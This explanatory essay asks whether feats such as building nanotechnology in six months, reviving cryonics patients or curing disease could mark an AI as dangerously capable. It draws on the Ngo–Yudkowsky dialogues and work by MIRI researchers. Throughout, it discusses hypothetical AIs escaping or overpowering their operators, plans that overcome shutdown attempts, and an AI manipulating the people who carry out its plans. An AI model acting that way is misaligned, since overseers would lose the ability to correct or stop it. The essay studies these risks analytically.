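# Pivotal Acts as a Test of AI Capability: Nanotechnology, Cryonics Revival and Disease Cures as Markers of Dangerous Competence

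## What a pivotal act is and how it became a measure of AI capability

Some writers on AI risk judge how dangerous an AI would be by asking whether it could do something that all of humanity would find very difficult. The usual example is building working nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble things molecule by molecule, within six months. Nobody has yet built such machines, despite decades of interest. These writers reason that an AI able to build them that quickly could also overpower people or escape their control if its aims conflicted with theirs. If it could not, it may be too weak to cause a catastrophe, and people could use it without first settling what its aims are.

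The test is appealing partly because people can check whether a working nanomachine exists, while there is no agreed way to measure how intelligent an AI is. It grew out of an older idea in the same literature, the pivotal act, and still relies on some of the same assumptions.

### The basic terms

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. A pivotal act is an action that changes the world enough to prevent a later AI catastrophe. Writers usually imagine someone using a powerful AI to carry it out. A marker task is a task that would count as evidence of dangerous competence if an AI completed it. Dangerous competence means enough ability to overpower or escape human control if the AI's aims conflicted with ours, though an AI could have this ability and never use it. An AI is passively safe if it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims.

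Nanotechnology here means machines that build things by placing molecules or atoms precisely, and that may copy themselves. It excludes materials such as the fine particles in sunscreen. In one of their later conversations, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with pivotal acts, what the finished invention would look like. Yudkowsky pointed to *Nanosystems*, Eric Drexler's 1992 book of designs for such machines. He meant a working version, corrected wherever Drexler had guessed wrong, which he thought was probably in a lot of places.

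In his *Foreword to Cryostasis Revival*, the cryobiologist Gregory Fahy defines cryonics as preserving people at cryogenic temperatures today for possible revival in the future. Cryonics revival would mean restoring a preserved person to life and health after legal death. In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov aim to list every method of resurrection that current science does not rule out. They call cryonics the best known of these methods and say that none is currently possible.

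Nanotechnology and cryonics revival are probably not independent markers. *Revival of Alcor Patients*, a planning document about reviving people preserved by the cryonics organisation Alcor, discusses medical nanorobots that could work inside tissue still at cryogenic temperature. If revival needs such machines, an AI that could revive a patient could also do a good deal of nanotechnology, and the cryonics example adds less separate evidence than it seems to.

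### The 2021 dialogue

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky began a long written conversation on Discord about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and thought alignment was extremely difficult. Ngo was more hopeful, partly because he expected AIs eventually to do most of the work. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated. Ngo opened by asking what kinds of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult.

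Yudkowsky answered with a scenario. Suppose somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the broad competence of a person, and developers can then scale it up to a dangerously superhuman level. In the best case, he said, only a very few actors have AGI for the first three months to two years, and they can still choose not to scale it to the point where it destroys the world. After that, too many people have the code, and one of them scales it too far. For humanity to survive, one of the early actors has to use its AGI for some feat that prevents this. The feat has to "flip the gameboard", as he put it, and the AI has to perform it without killing everybody.

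This scenario is a proposal about what someone should do with AGI, but it also implies how capable the AGI would have to be. The act must be beyond humans alone, since otherwise they could do it now, and Yudkowsky knew of no pivotal act that people could do unaided. He also wanted the least dangerous and most easily aligned act that would still be enough. Together, these conditions pick out the weakest AI that could do the job.

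His example of that level was to build self-replicating nanosystems that work in the open air and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models. He said immediately that this was not his plan. Such machines would have to operate in the complicated open world, and keeping them harmless would take far more alignment work than the easiest pivotal act. He had another act in mind, which he described as more alignable but did not name. He used "melt all GPUs" to convey both the "requisite power level" and how politically unacceptable any sufficient act would be. The example also let him tell anyone outraged by it that he did not intend to do it.

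Ngo suggested a different pivotal act, having AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would need even more dangerous abilities. He considered the ability to engineer nanosystems lethally dangerous, but less so than the ability to write AI code or model human psychology in great detail. Nanotechnology was roughly the least dangerous ability that he thought might be enough for a pivotal act. This ordering was his judgement, and he offered no measurements to support it.

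Yudkowsky also discussed theorem proving. He said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would turn to that line of research at once, because it seemed plausible to him to build an AI that was superhuman at formal proofs and not much else. He could not think of a theorem that would help. As this example shows, he chose tasks that would be sufficient to avert catastrophe, and their difficulty was a consequence of that requirement.

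Yudkowsky later added a note asking readers not to announce what his "main idea" was, and to report instead what he had replied to whom. Read that way, the transcript supports only the modest claim that in September 2021 he sketched a hypothetical and used melted GPUs to indicate a level of power, without proposing a test for AI systems. The figure of three months to two years is also an estimate given in conversation, not one derived from a model. Ngo said that his own intuitions about pivotal acts were not very specific, and that he was quite uncertain about the geopolitics and about how much time would pass between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that threatens everyone.

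### The Arbital definition and its revision

The idea predates the dialogue, since MIRI had already recommended building systems with "the bare minimum of capabilities for ending the acute risk period", a phrase repeated in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. The label took longer to catch on. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* describes only starting to hear people discuss it in 2020, seeing it spread rapidly once MIRI released the 2021 conversations, and thinking that most people had picked it up from context without reading the definition.

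That definition appeared on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles to which Yudkowsky contributed. "Pivotal" had earlier covered any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, whether good or bad. An AI with the wrong aims taking over the universe was a pivotal event, and so was an action that stopped it. In November 2021 an editor narrowed the term with Yudkowsky's agreement. The revised *Pivotal act* page applies it only to actions that make a large *positive* difference a billion years later, by securing a win or making one much more likely. Events that make a large negative difference were renamed "existential catastrophes", and the two together became "astronomically significant events". According to the page, the term was changed because alignment researchers kept finding that they had no precise term for the winning actions alone.

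The page also marks the term as guarded, which is a request not to use it more broadly than defined. It shows how strict the term is meant to be with a metaphor about a deck of cards, in which the aces are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human. Red aces are good, black aces are bad, and cards are dealt until an ace turns up. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, but one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would not qualify, even though it would be highly desirable.

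Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes nanotechnology on the condition that it gives the operators a direct route to something else on the list, such as preventing hostile superintelligences or making people far more intelligent than anyone now alive. In one of Arbital's worked examples, an AI can build molecular machines but is restricted from modelling human minds in detail. Its operators use it to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, which yields half a million researcher-years per calendar year. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but they would work far faster than the people they were racing.

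Curing cancer is on the list of things that do *not* qualify as pivotal acts, along with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that has been open since 1859. Both would be great achievements, but neither would help solve the alignment problem. The same presumably goes for reviving a cryonics patient. So a task can be extremely hard for humanity without being pivotal, and people who use cryonics revival or a disease cure as a marker have moved away from the original concept without saying so. They are looking for other tasks that might require the level of ability that pivotal acts were meant to indicate. Whether a given task requires that level is a factual question that the definition of a pivotal act cannot settle.

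Arbital comes closest to an explicit measure of AI capability in a remark on "advanced agents", which it treats as agents with enough cognitive capacity to cause an astronomically significant event, positive or negative. This measure is based on what an AI could bring about, not how it works inside. Including negative events matters because wrecking the world is plausibly much easier than securing it. If so, an AI could become dangerous some time before it could perform any pivotal act in the revised, benign sense, and someone who watched only for the benign kind would think it was safe for too long.

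### A plan and a yardstick

A pivotal act, such as melting every GPU, can be discussed as a plan that somebody ought to carry out or as a measure of how capable a given AI is, based on whether the AI could do it. Much of the dispute over pivotal acts has been about the plan. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* objects that an institution aiming or willing to carry out such an act produces harmful side effects, which might outweigh the benefit or prevent the act from happening. It still supports a large change of course by humanity as a whole, and objects mainly to getting all of that change from a single person, institution or AI. MIRI shifted its strategy in 2023 to make policy one of its main objectives, after the release of ChatGPT and the public discussion that followed made meaningful regulation look more likely.

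None of this affects the use of pivotal acts as a measure of AI capability. Even if melting other people's chips were illegal and a terrible idea, learning that an AI could do it would still be informative. Someone can also accept nanotechnology as a sign of dangerous ability without wanting any laboratory to attempt a pivotal act. Only the use of such tasks as a measure is relevant to whether they can separate dangerous AI from merely useful AI.

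In their later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky used "invent nanotech" as the threshold for AI capability. Ngo suggested that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, does only a very small part of the work of inventing nanotech, because it cannot generate new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky agreed, and said this was why "DeepMind did not take over the world last year". He said AlphaFold lacked the concepts, the machinery to invent them and the machinery to do anything with them. Similarly, he thought some successor to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, might hold its own in a debate with an economics professor by paraphrasing arguments it had read, but that this would not enable it to design nanotechnology. He did expect a system powerful enough to invent nanotech to notice that the world contains humans, and asked why it wouldn't.

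In its present form, the test also gives the AI a deadline of six months. Without a deadline, success might show very little, since humanity could conceivably reach nanotechnology over many decades with AI as one tool among others. This limit is different from two other periods Yudkowsky mentions. One is the three months to two years that he thought AGI might stay in few hands. The other is the six months in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, where he guesses that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in that time if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. His point there was that alignment is possible in principle.

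During the September session, Soares had tried to pin down the disagreement by asking whether systems capable of a pivotal act would, without significant alignment effort, use their outputs to steer the future. Ngo thought the answer mattered a lot for the act of doing better alignment research, and maybe for some others, but not for all pivotal acts or necessarily most of them. Soares's question was about what such an AI *would* do, while the capability test depends on what it *could* do, and so on whether success at a marker task implies danger. An AI might conceivably design superb molecular machines and be hopeless at everything else, in which case the test would give a false alarm.

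Failing a test based on pivotal acts may not mean that an AI is safe. An AI that could not design a single working nanomachine might still be good enough at breaking into computers, or at persuading people, to escape its operators' control. Whether passing the test implies danger is a separate question, and a yes to either question would not settle the other.

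## What makes a task very difficult for all of humanity

Whether success at a marker task is evidence of danger depends partly on why humanity finds the task difficult. Greater intelligence would not have helped much with many of the things people have left undone. A task may need an enormous amount of labour, or it may consist of steps that must happen in sequence, so that extra workers cannot speed it up. Perhaps nobody knows how to do it, or some essential equipment is scarce. People may also fail to agree on doing it together, or may not want it enough to pay for it. Only some of these obstacles have much to do with intelligence, and an AI that overcame one would not necessarily overcome the others.

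### Labour, equipment, time, knowledge, coordination and will

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States, was difficult in several of these ways at once. It officially lasted from 18 June 1942 to 25 August 1947 and employed over 130,000 people, according to the National Park Service, which is roughly the number at its peak. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* puts the number who worked on it at some point, including janitors and security guards, at well over 600,000. Most of these people were not doing physics. The project cost nearly $2 billion, and Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project* attributes over 80 percent of that to building and operating the plants that produced the fissile material.

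Apollo, the American programme that put people on the Moon, needed even more workers. President Kennedy proposed the goal to Congress on 25 May 1961. The first of the six landings came about eight years later, in 1969, and the last in 1972, according to the encyclopedia entry *Apollo Program*. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that the number of contractor employees rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, while NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 to 36,000 by 1966. NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* gives a peak of 433,000 people: 390,000 in industry, 33,000 in NASA centres and 10,000 in universities. Both counts come to more than 400,000.

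These totals are a poor guide to how clever anyone had to be. If a task is hard only because it needs a lot of ordinary office work, an AI company could finish it by running 100,000 copies of a system no smarter than an average engineer. Physical work would also need robots or hired people. Success would mostly show how much computing power and machinery the AI had, rather than unusual ability. That scale could still matter for safety, since 100,000 ordinary workers with bad intentions would be a serious problem.

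Difficulty that comes from scarce equipment is an even weaker sign of the competence a task requires. In 1943, a physicist who fully understood the atomic bomb could not have built one until the plants produced enough uranium or plutonium.

Serial time is the part of a project's duration that adding workers cannot shorten. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett, both MIRI researchers at the time, give the example of a proof that would take a mathematician 12 hours. A manager cannot simply split it into 4-hour pieces for three people, because nobody knows in advance what the later pieces will be. Similarly, they argue, a scientist who had only four hours on the Manhattan Project could not have caught up and done useful work. An AI that thinks faster than people would shorten this kind of serial time,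 but its speed would not directly shorten physical waits, such as the time a crystal takes to grow.

Of the reasons a task can be difficult, missing knowledge comes closest to testing intelligence. The Riemann hypothesis, one of Arbital's examples of a great achievement that would not be pivotal, stayed open from 1859 until November 2026 despite a million-dollar prize. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then announced a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups of specialists confirmed it the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. Humanity had lacked an argument, and finding it did not require anyone to build a factory or wait for a reaction to finish.

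Much of the difficulty of melting all GPUs, Yudkowsky's best-known example, comes from a lack of coordination. If everyone who owned GPUs agreed to get rid of them, they could do it with ordinary industrial shredders. Because the owners don't agree, the example uses self-replicating machines that would work without their permission. An AI might instead persuade or threaten the owners. These methods require quite different abilities, and an observer who saw only that the GPUs were gone could not tell which abilities the AI had.

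The Moon is also an example of lack of will. Nobody walked on it for half a century after 1972, although six missions had already landed people there. NASA's workforce had already fallen by 190,000 by the year of the first landing, and stood at 126,000 in 1974. NASA's history of its Apollo engineers describes diminishing enthusiasm outside the agency for an ambitious successor to Apollo, and a budget that began to fall in fiscal year 1966. An AI that got people back to the Moon in 1990 would have done something humanity had failed to do for 18 years, but that failure had little to do with a lack of intelligence.

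### Gillen and Barnett's definition of a hard task

Separating tasks like these requires looking at how a task works as well as whether people have done it. Gillen and Barnett call a task "hard" only if it has a very large search space, is outcome-oriented, and contains novel and diverse obstacles. They explicitly do not use the word for every task that a human would find difficult.

The search space is the set of all sequences of actions that someone could try. In a hard task, success takes many actions, and only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences succeed. A lock with 50 dials of ten digits each has this property, since it has 10^50 settings, too many for anyone to try, and only one opens it. But the lock is not a hard task in Gillen and Barnett's sense, because it presents the same obstacle over and over.

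A task is outcome-oriented if the person setting it can describe the result but not the steps. Asking someone for a cake and leaving them to work out how to make it is more outcome-oriented than giving them exact instructions for baking one. Curing cancer is outcome-oriented because a doctor can describe success, such as a treatment that removes all of a patient's cancer cells and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed, but nobody can write down the procedure. Gillen and Barnett do not mean that humans could never find it with enough effort.

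Novelty means the AI has to do things it was not initially trained to do. Gillen and Barnett admit they haven't defined this precisely, but they have in mind a rough scale that runs from copying training data, through finding Go strategies nobody has seen before, to inventing special relativity from scratch.

Diversity means that the obstacles require a wide range of skills. In one example, the designer of a fusion rocket has to negotiate with a steel producer, test the steel, and renegotiate or switch suppliers if it isn't good. A programmer who wants extremely efficient code may have to track down strange hardware faults. Different resources, which here include money, energy, knowledge and other people's labour, can also run short at different times.

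Their main example is curing cancer, which they compare with the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the development of microbiology and quantum mechanics. They put the Manhattan Project at three years, less than its official lifetime, because they count only the time spent designing and producing the bomb. They have no estimate of the work needed to cure cancer, so they use the work already done, by thousands of researchers over decades, as a lower bound. That seems reasonable for researchers of human ability, but a much better researcher might have avoided many of the dead ends.

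Fermat's Last Theorem fits this list less well than the other examples. Proving it involves a vast search and an outcome that anyone can state in a line, but a mathematician doesn't have to negotiate with a steel producer. The same is true of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician James Maynard also told Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much of the Riemann proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques. Alpöge directed the search towards certain avenues, though he said that Claude far outpaced him near the end. If proving the Riemann hypothesis counts as a hard task, then an AI has already done much of one, but without showing that it could handle the variety of obstacles in a project like Apollo. Gillen and Barnett rely heavily on that variety when they go on to argue that an AI able to do hard tasks would be dangerous.

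### A task that nobody has paid for

The imaginary Moon landing of 1990 is a useful test of the definition. Apollo's engineers had already found a sequence of actions that worked, and someone could have described much of the job by those actions, as building the rocket again and flying it the same way. Some obstacles would have been new, since suppliers close and experienced engineers retire, but there would have been far fewer obstacles than in 1961 and a much smaller search space. By the definition, then, repeating Apollo is much easier than Apollo was, even if nobody does it for decades, and that seems right.

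That answer assumes that the AI's operators also give it Apollo's budget. If they give it only the goal, it has to raise the money and recruit the workforce from a public that has lost interest. Gillen and Barnett treat shortages of money and labour as obstacles, so the same landing becomes a harder task without funding. Assembling hundreds of thousands of people and a large share of a national budget by itself would also be more alarming than the landing, because it would show something about the AI's power over people, whatever it then built. The description of a marker task should therefore state the resources the AI starts with as well as the outcome it has to reach.

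It can also be difficult to tell whether a task is hard or merely unfunded. A rare disease may have no cure because nobody has paid for the research, because the research would be very difficult, or both, and people may never find out which without funding a serious attempt. Nanotechnology and cryonics revival raise the same problem. Decades without success are good evidence of difficulty only to the extent that capable people with adequate funding tried.

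### Ngo's scale of people and time

Ngo later proposed a way of grading AI systems that leaves out funding and organisation. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) defines a t-AGI as a system that does better than most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has only time t. A 1-second AGI would beat experts at recognising objects in images and answering trivia. A 1-hour AGI would beat them at exams, short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs. A 1-month AGI would beat them at supervising large projects and making novel scientific discoveries, and a 1-year AGI would beat humans at basically everything. Researchers have since measured a related quantity, an AI's time horizon, on specific sets of tasks.

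For groups, Ngo adds a second number. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together on tasks for time t. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. "All of humanity for six months" would be (6 months, 8 billion), a slightly lower bar because people have half as much time.

The people in the comparison work together on the task, so lack of coordination or will can't be what makes it difficult. Lack of labour is nearly ruled out too. Eight billion people working for six months would supply 4 billion person-years. The Manhattan Project would have used 390,000 person-years if its peak workforce had been there for all three years, and Apollo about 3.5 million if its peak workforce had been there for all eight. Both figures are too high, since the workforces took years to build up. Humanity could have staffed Apollo more than a thousand times over, but it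 is hard to believe that any number of people could have reached the Moon within six months of Kennedy's speech. The obstacles would have been serial time, missing knowledge, and equipment that nobody could build quickly enough.

A single marker task cannot place an AI on Ngo's scale, because his definition covers *most* cognitive tasks. A chess program could probably beat all eight billion people conferring over their moves, but would still be useless at nearly everything else. An AI that built nanotechnology would have to be much broader than a chess program, but how much broader depends on what building nanotechnology requires, which can't be determined from the scale.

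Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. One reader told Ngo that summarising a 10,000-page book and doing novel research on a new kind of lidar, which measures distance with lasers, could both take a person a month. The reader expected language models to manage the summary fairly soon, but thought they would never manage the research without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, though he expected the gaps to be shorter than people would otherwise think. He also argued that projects longer than a year can almost always be divided into parts that don't require the full context. This argument is least convincing where knowledge is missing, because working out how to divide up a problem can be most of the work of solving it.

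### What the deadline adds

Ngo sets a time limit for the humans but none for the AI. The marker task gives the AI six months to do a job that might take humanity decades. If it would take decades, an AI that succeeds has done more than beat all of humanity working for six months, because it has matched decades of humanity's work on that one task.

A simple formula shows what this requires:

T = L/s + E/r

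T is how long the project takes with the AI. L is how long people would spend on thinking and labour, and E is how long they would spend waiting for experiments. The AI speeds up the thinking and labour by a factor of s and the experiments by a factor of r.

As a made-up example, suppose L is 20 years and E is 10 years, so people would need 30 years in total. If the AI makes thinking and labour 100 times faster but doesn't speed up the experiments, then T = 20/100 + 10/1 = 10.2 years, which is only about three times faster overall. Even an AI that thought infinitely fast would need 10 years for the experiments. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law.

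To finish in six months, or 0.5 years, the same AI has only 0.3 years for experiments, because everything else takes 0.2 years. It has to cut 10 years of experiments to 0.3, so r is about 33. The table gives the r needed to meet the deadline at other speeds of thinking and labour.

| Speed-up of thinking and labour (s) | Years spent on thinking and labour | Years left for experiments | Speed-up of experiments needed (r) |
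|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.50 | 0 | no value is enough |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.30 | about 33 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.48 | about 21 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.50 | 20 |

Beyond a certain point, faster thinking hardly helps, and success depends on the experiments. An AI could save time by predicting results well enough to need far fewer experiments, or by running experiments very fast. Predicting well from little evidence is close to what people usually mean by scientific intelligence. Running experiments fast may take clever design, or it may just take money. If the experiments don't depend on one another, an institution with 33 laboratories could get much of the required speed-up by using all the laboratories at once. So anyone using the test would need to know how many experiments the AI ran and what equipment it had.

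An AI can also be good at prediction in only a narrow area. The forum post *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* points out that finding the structure of one protein used to take a PhD, while DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts one in about a minute of computing time. If a PhD takes four years, this step is now around two million times faster. Yet Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed that AlphaFold was a long way from being able to invent nanotechnology. A huge speed-up in one kind of experiment is much weaker evidence of that ability than a moderate speed-up across all the experiments a project needs.

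The formula assumes that nobody thinks while the experiments are running. If thinking and experiments overlapped completely, the project would take as long as the slower of the two, and r would have to be 20 instead of 33. More importantly, the formula uses one value of r for everything. In a real project, the AI might replace some experiments with calculation and be unable to speed up others at all. If a single unavoidable step takes a year, as a clinical trial might, no AI can meet a six-month deadline, so failing to meet it would not be evidence that the AI was passively safe.

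Forecasts of very rapid progress depend on the same term. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. With the invented numbers above, replacing only the researchers cuts 30 years to about 10, and reaching months also requires much faster experiments. The post on curing disease goes further. It imagines AI that designs, runs and analyses its own experiments better than the best scientists, and concludes that we would have no good way to bound how fast biomedicine could move. The longest unavoidable wait would be a bound, although people may not know its length beforehand.

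In mathematics E is close to zero, and recent results have been correspondingly fast. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of how its agents settled whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff passed that result to other agents working on the full problem, and a group of around 10,000 reached the answer about 88 hours after the first agents had started. Writing the proof in a form that software could check took another 17 hours.

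Taken literally, the test is to do within six months what all of humanity finds very difficult. OpenAI's agents and, with Alpöge's help, Claude have therefore already passed it in mathematics. Their results are strong evidence of a large s but not evidence about r, because neither problem required waiting for an experiment. Working nanotechnology would require experiments, because a molecular machine has to work in the physical world.

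## The argument that an AI able to do such tasks would be dangerous

An AI that built working nanotechnology within six months would have shown that it could build nanotechnology. Concluding that it could also escape its operators or overpower people takes several more steps. The writers who draw this conclusion rarely list the steps in one place, but their arguments fit an outline of five premises:

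1. People can specify the task only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps.
2. To reach the outcome, the AI has to search flexibly for ways past obstacles that nobody foresaw.
3. The skills it uses in this search carry over to other aims.
4. Those skills are good enough for escaping human control or overpowering people.
5. The AI's aims may not be ours.

Premise 1 describes the task, and premises 2 to 4 concern the AI's ability. If all four are true, an AI that completes the task has dangerous competence. Premise 5 concerns motive. If it is false, the AI would be able to cause a catastrophe but might never want to.

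It is better to give each premise a probability than to treat the list as a proof. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote *An artificially structured argument for expecting AI ruin* after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger supplies them, but says that people who expect ruin reached that view by weighing many lines of evidence. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's September 2021 dialogue, Ngo summarised Yudkowsky as saying that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need" a general search ability. Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary for every possible design. His claims were about the AIs that people are likely to build first. A marker task can therefore be strong evidence of danger only for AIs built in roughly the ways he had in mind.

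### Why hard tasks take flexible search

Gillen and Barnett defend the first two premises in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*. Their definition of a hard task already includes premise 1. They argue that an AI able to do hard tasks must be approximately consequentialist. By this they mean that its behaviour fits the description of choosing actions to bring about some future outcome, not that it follows the ethical theory of the same name.

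A goal is consequentialist, in their sense, if we can judge success from the outcome alone:

P(success | actions, outcome) = P(success | outcome)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". If a patient's cancer is gone and she is otherwise unharmed, the doctor has succeeded, whichever drug worked. A rule such as "always act kindly" is different, because checking whether an AI followed it requires looking at what the AI did along the way.

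Gillen and Barnett think hard tasks involve far too many possible obstacles for an AI to complete them in practice by following memorised strategies. Suppose, for example, that a project has 30 obstacles, each of which can take ten forms, and that the right response to each depends on all the earlier ones. An AI would need 10^30 stored plans to cover every combination, but it would have to solve only 30 problems if it worked out each response when the obstacle arrived. Stored plans would also be useless against an obstacle that nobody had imagined during training.

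Hard tasks also require learning, since nobody can train an AI in advance on facts that nobody has discovered. One of Gillen and Barnett's examples is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do difficult calculations. Another is Hodgkin and Huxley's work on how nerves carry signals, which depended on someone first noticing that some squid have nerve fibres large enough to take an electrode. A human supervisor could decide what the AI should learn next, but would have to understand the problem well enough to see what was missing, so the research would go at roughly human speed. If the supervisor just accepted the AI's suggestions, the AI would be directing its own learning.

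Testing an AI before giving it a marker task may miss abilities that it gains during the project. A six-month deadline makes close supervision even less realistic, because people would have to review decades' worth of research decisions in that time.

Gillen and Barnett's argument only requires the AI to be consequentialist enough to do hard tasks. They don't claim that it would pursue its goal by any means necessary. It might have constraints on its behaviour, and it might fail when an obstacle is too unusual, like a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but not from being knocked over. They also think that parts of their argument are likely to contain mistakes, and that some of these could plausibly change the conclusions dramatically.

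Gillen and Barnett reason that if an AI has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal, it can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. That seems right, but people trying to control the AI may not be the same kind of obstacle as an impure chemical or a faulty instrument. Someone could therefore accept everything Gillen and Barnett say about search and still doubt premise 4.

### Red cars and blue cars

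Yudkowsky argued for premise 3 by comparing a useful task, such as designing nanosystems, to driving a red car, and something like taking over the world to driving a blue one. He said it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones, because the two jobs have so much in common that training for one produces the ability to do the other. Simply never training an AI on blue cars would not make it unable to drive them. Developers might manage to build one that could drive blue cars but refused to, which would be an achievement in alignment.

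Red and blue cars differ only in their paint, so the comparison works only if the two tasks also differ superficially. Yudkowsky thought they did, because he saw both as search problems. In notation he did not use himself, let f give the result of any action x, and let U score results. The AI searches for an action that makes U(f(x)) high. For a nanotechnology project, U measures how well the machine works. If U measured freedom from human control instead, the AI could use the same search procedure and the same f.

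But f has to cover the relevant part of the world. An AI that predicted molecules very well and people badly would have little idea what to say to a guard. Whether skills carry over therefore depends on how general the search procedure is and on how much the AI knows, or can quickly learn, about people and computers. The driving comparison is much more convincing about the search procedure than about the knowledge.

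Yudkowsky drew part of his evidence from evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, yet the resulting brains could build nuclear power plants. He also recalled a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training in many specific subjects. GPT-3 then generalised even more than Yudkowsky had argued AI would. Both cases show that training on one thing can produce a general ability, but they don't show how much general ability an AI would gain from learning nanotechnology.

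He also considered whether an AI could be good *only* at designing nanosystems, without being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people. His answer was "Perhaps, but not by default". Such an AI would be a little like a beaver, which builds dams using specialised abilities and has no general ability to learn new subjects. He wasn't sure he could explain how he knew this wasn't the default. In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that inventing nanotechnology would involve throwing away generalisations that had governed earlier answers, finding new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask, all in areas that would take too much computation to simulate a billion times for training. This makes a beaver-like AI less plausible, but it is only how he expected the work to go, since nobody has done it.

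Soares restated the argument in terms of plans rather than the kind of mind that produces them. A plan that reliably reaches a distant goal must include ways to recover when something goes wrong. An attempt to shut the AI down is one more thing that could disrupt the plan, so a good plan would tend to overcome it unless someone had deliberately made an exception. Yudkowsky liked this framing. Soares added that one can infer little about a plan's goal from its effectiveness.

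### STEM-level AGI

Bensinger uses a different threshold, which he calls STEM-level AGI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A STEM-level AGI has the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as humans do. Like many clever people, it might still be bad at physics because it had never studied the subject. Bensinger chose the term because OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, might already count as AGI on some definitions.

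A single marker task is a poor test of whether an AI has reached STEM-level AGI. An AI with a narrow skill, like a beaver's skill at building dams, could conceivably build nanotechnology without being able to reason about geology. A STEM-level AGI, meanwhile, only has to match human reasoning, so it might be nowhere near able to do in six months what humanity has failed to do in decades.

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* includes the premise that, without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will scale up early STEM-level AGIs until they can kill all humans. The argument therefore doesn't depend on STEM-level ability alone being enough to overpower everyone. Bensinger thinks humanity is very likely to destroy itself within five years of inventing STEM-level AGI, and possibly within three months or a year. If he is right, an AI building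 nanotechnology would still be a sign of danger, but anyone who waited for it before becoming concerned would have waited too long.

### Systems that understand much and pursue little

Ngo's first objection was that an AI could understand the world better than people do and still be less inclined to pursue goals in it. He thought a system trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of the mental machinery that people use to act on their goals. He took GPT-3 as some evidence for this, since it could do several reasoning tasks without being very "agentic", by which he meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods.

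Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and that he didn't expect more of the same to lead to true AGI. He also denied that solving intellectual problems is separate from acting in the world, since every AI output affects the world. If an AI designs a nanomachine, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether it sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or a person retypes it into an email.

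Ngo then narrowed his example to an AI that plans only for hypothetical situations and doesn't carry out its plans. Yudkowsky agreed that such an AI could exist and might be noticeably less dangerous, but said that if someone gave it the real world as its hypothetical situation, it would be planning for the real world with no internal change. Soares pointed out that describing a plan is still different from executing one. Yudkowsky accepted this, but said the planner was only "one line of outer shell command away" from doing both.

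This reply is a strong argument about what the AI could do, because a planner able to work out how to defeat its operators would have most of what dangerous competence requires, even if it never used that ability. It is a weaker argument about what would happen, because someone else would have to add the missing line or carry out the plan, and the outcome would depend on that person's motives as well as the AI's.

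Ngo also suggested that training might produce an AI that spent 99% of its time on its assigned problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plans. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, and that the proportion would have to be so small that the AI never finished the thought.

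In a more practical version of the objection, Ngo imagined an AI that ran experiments very well for a few hours or days but lost track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky thought limiting an AI this way was a sensible but unreliable precaution. He recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or pieces of words, that still worked at about 4,000. An AI that forgot everything after a week could complete a six-month marker task only if people or other software kept track of the project for it, so its success would be evidence about the whole team.

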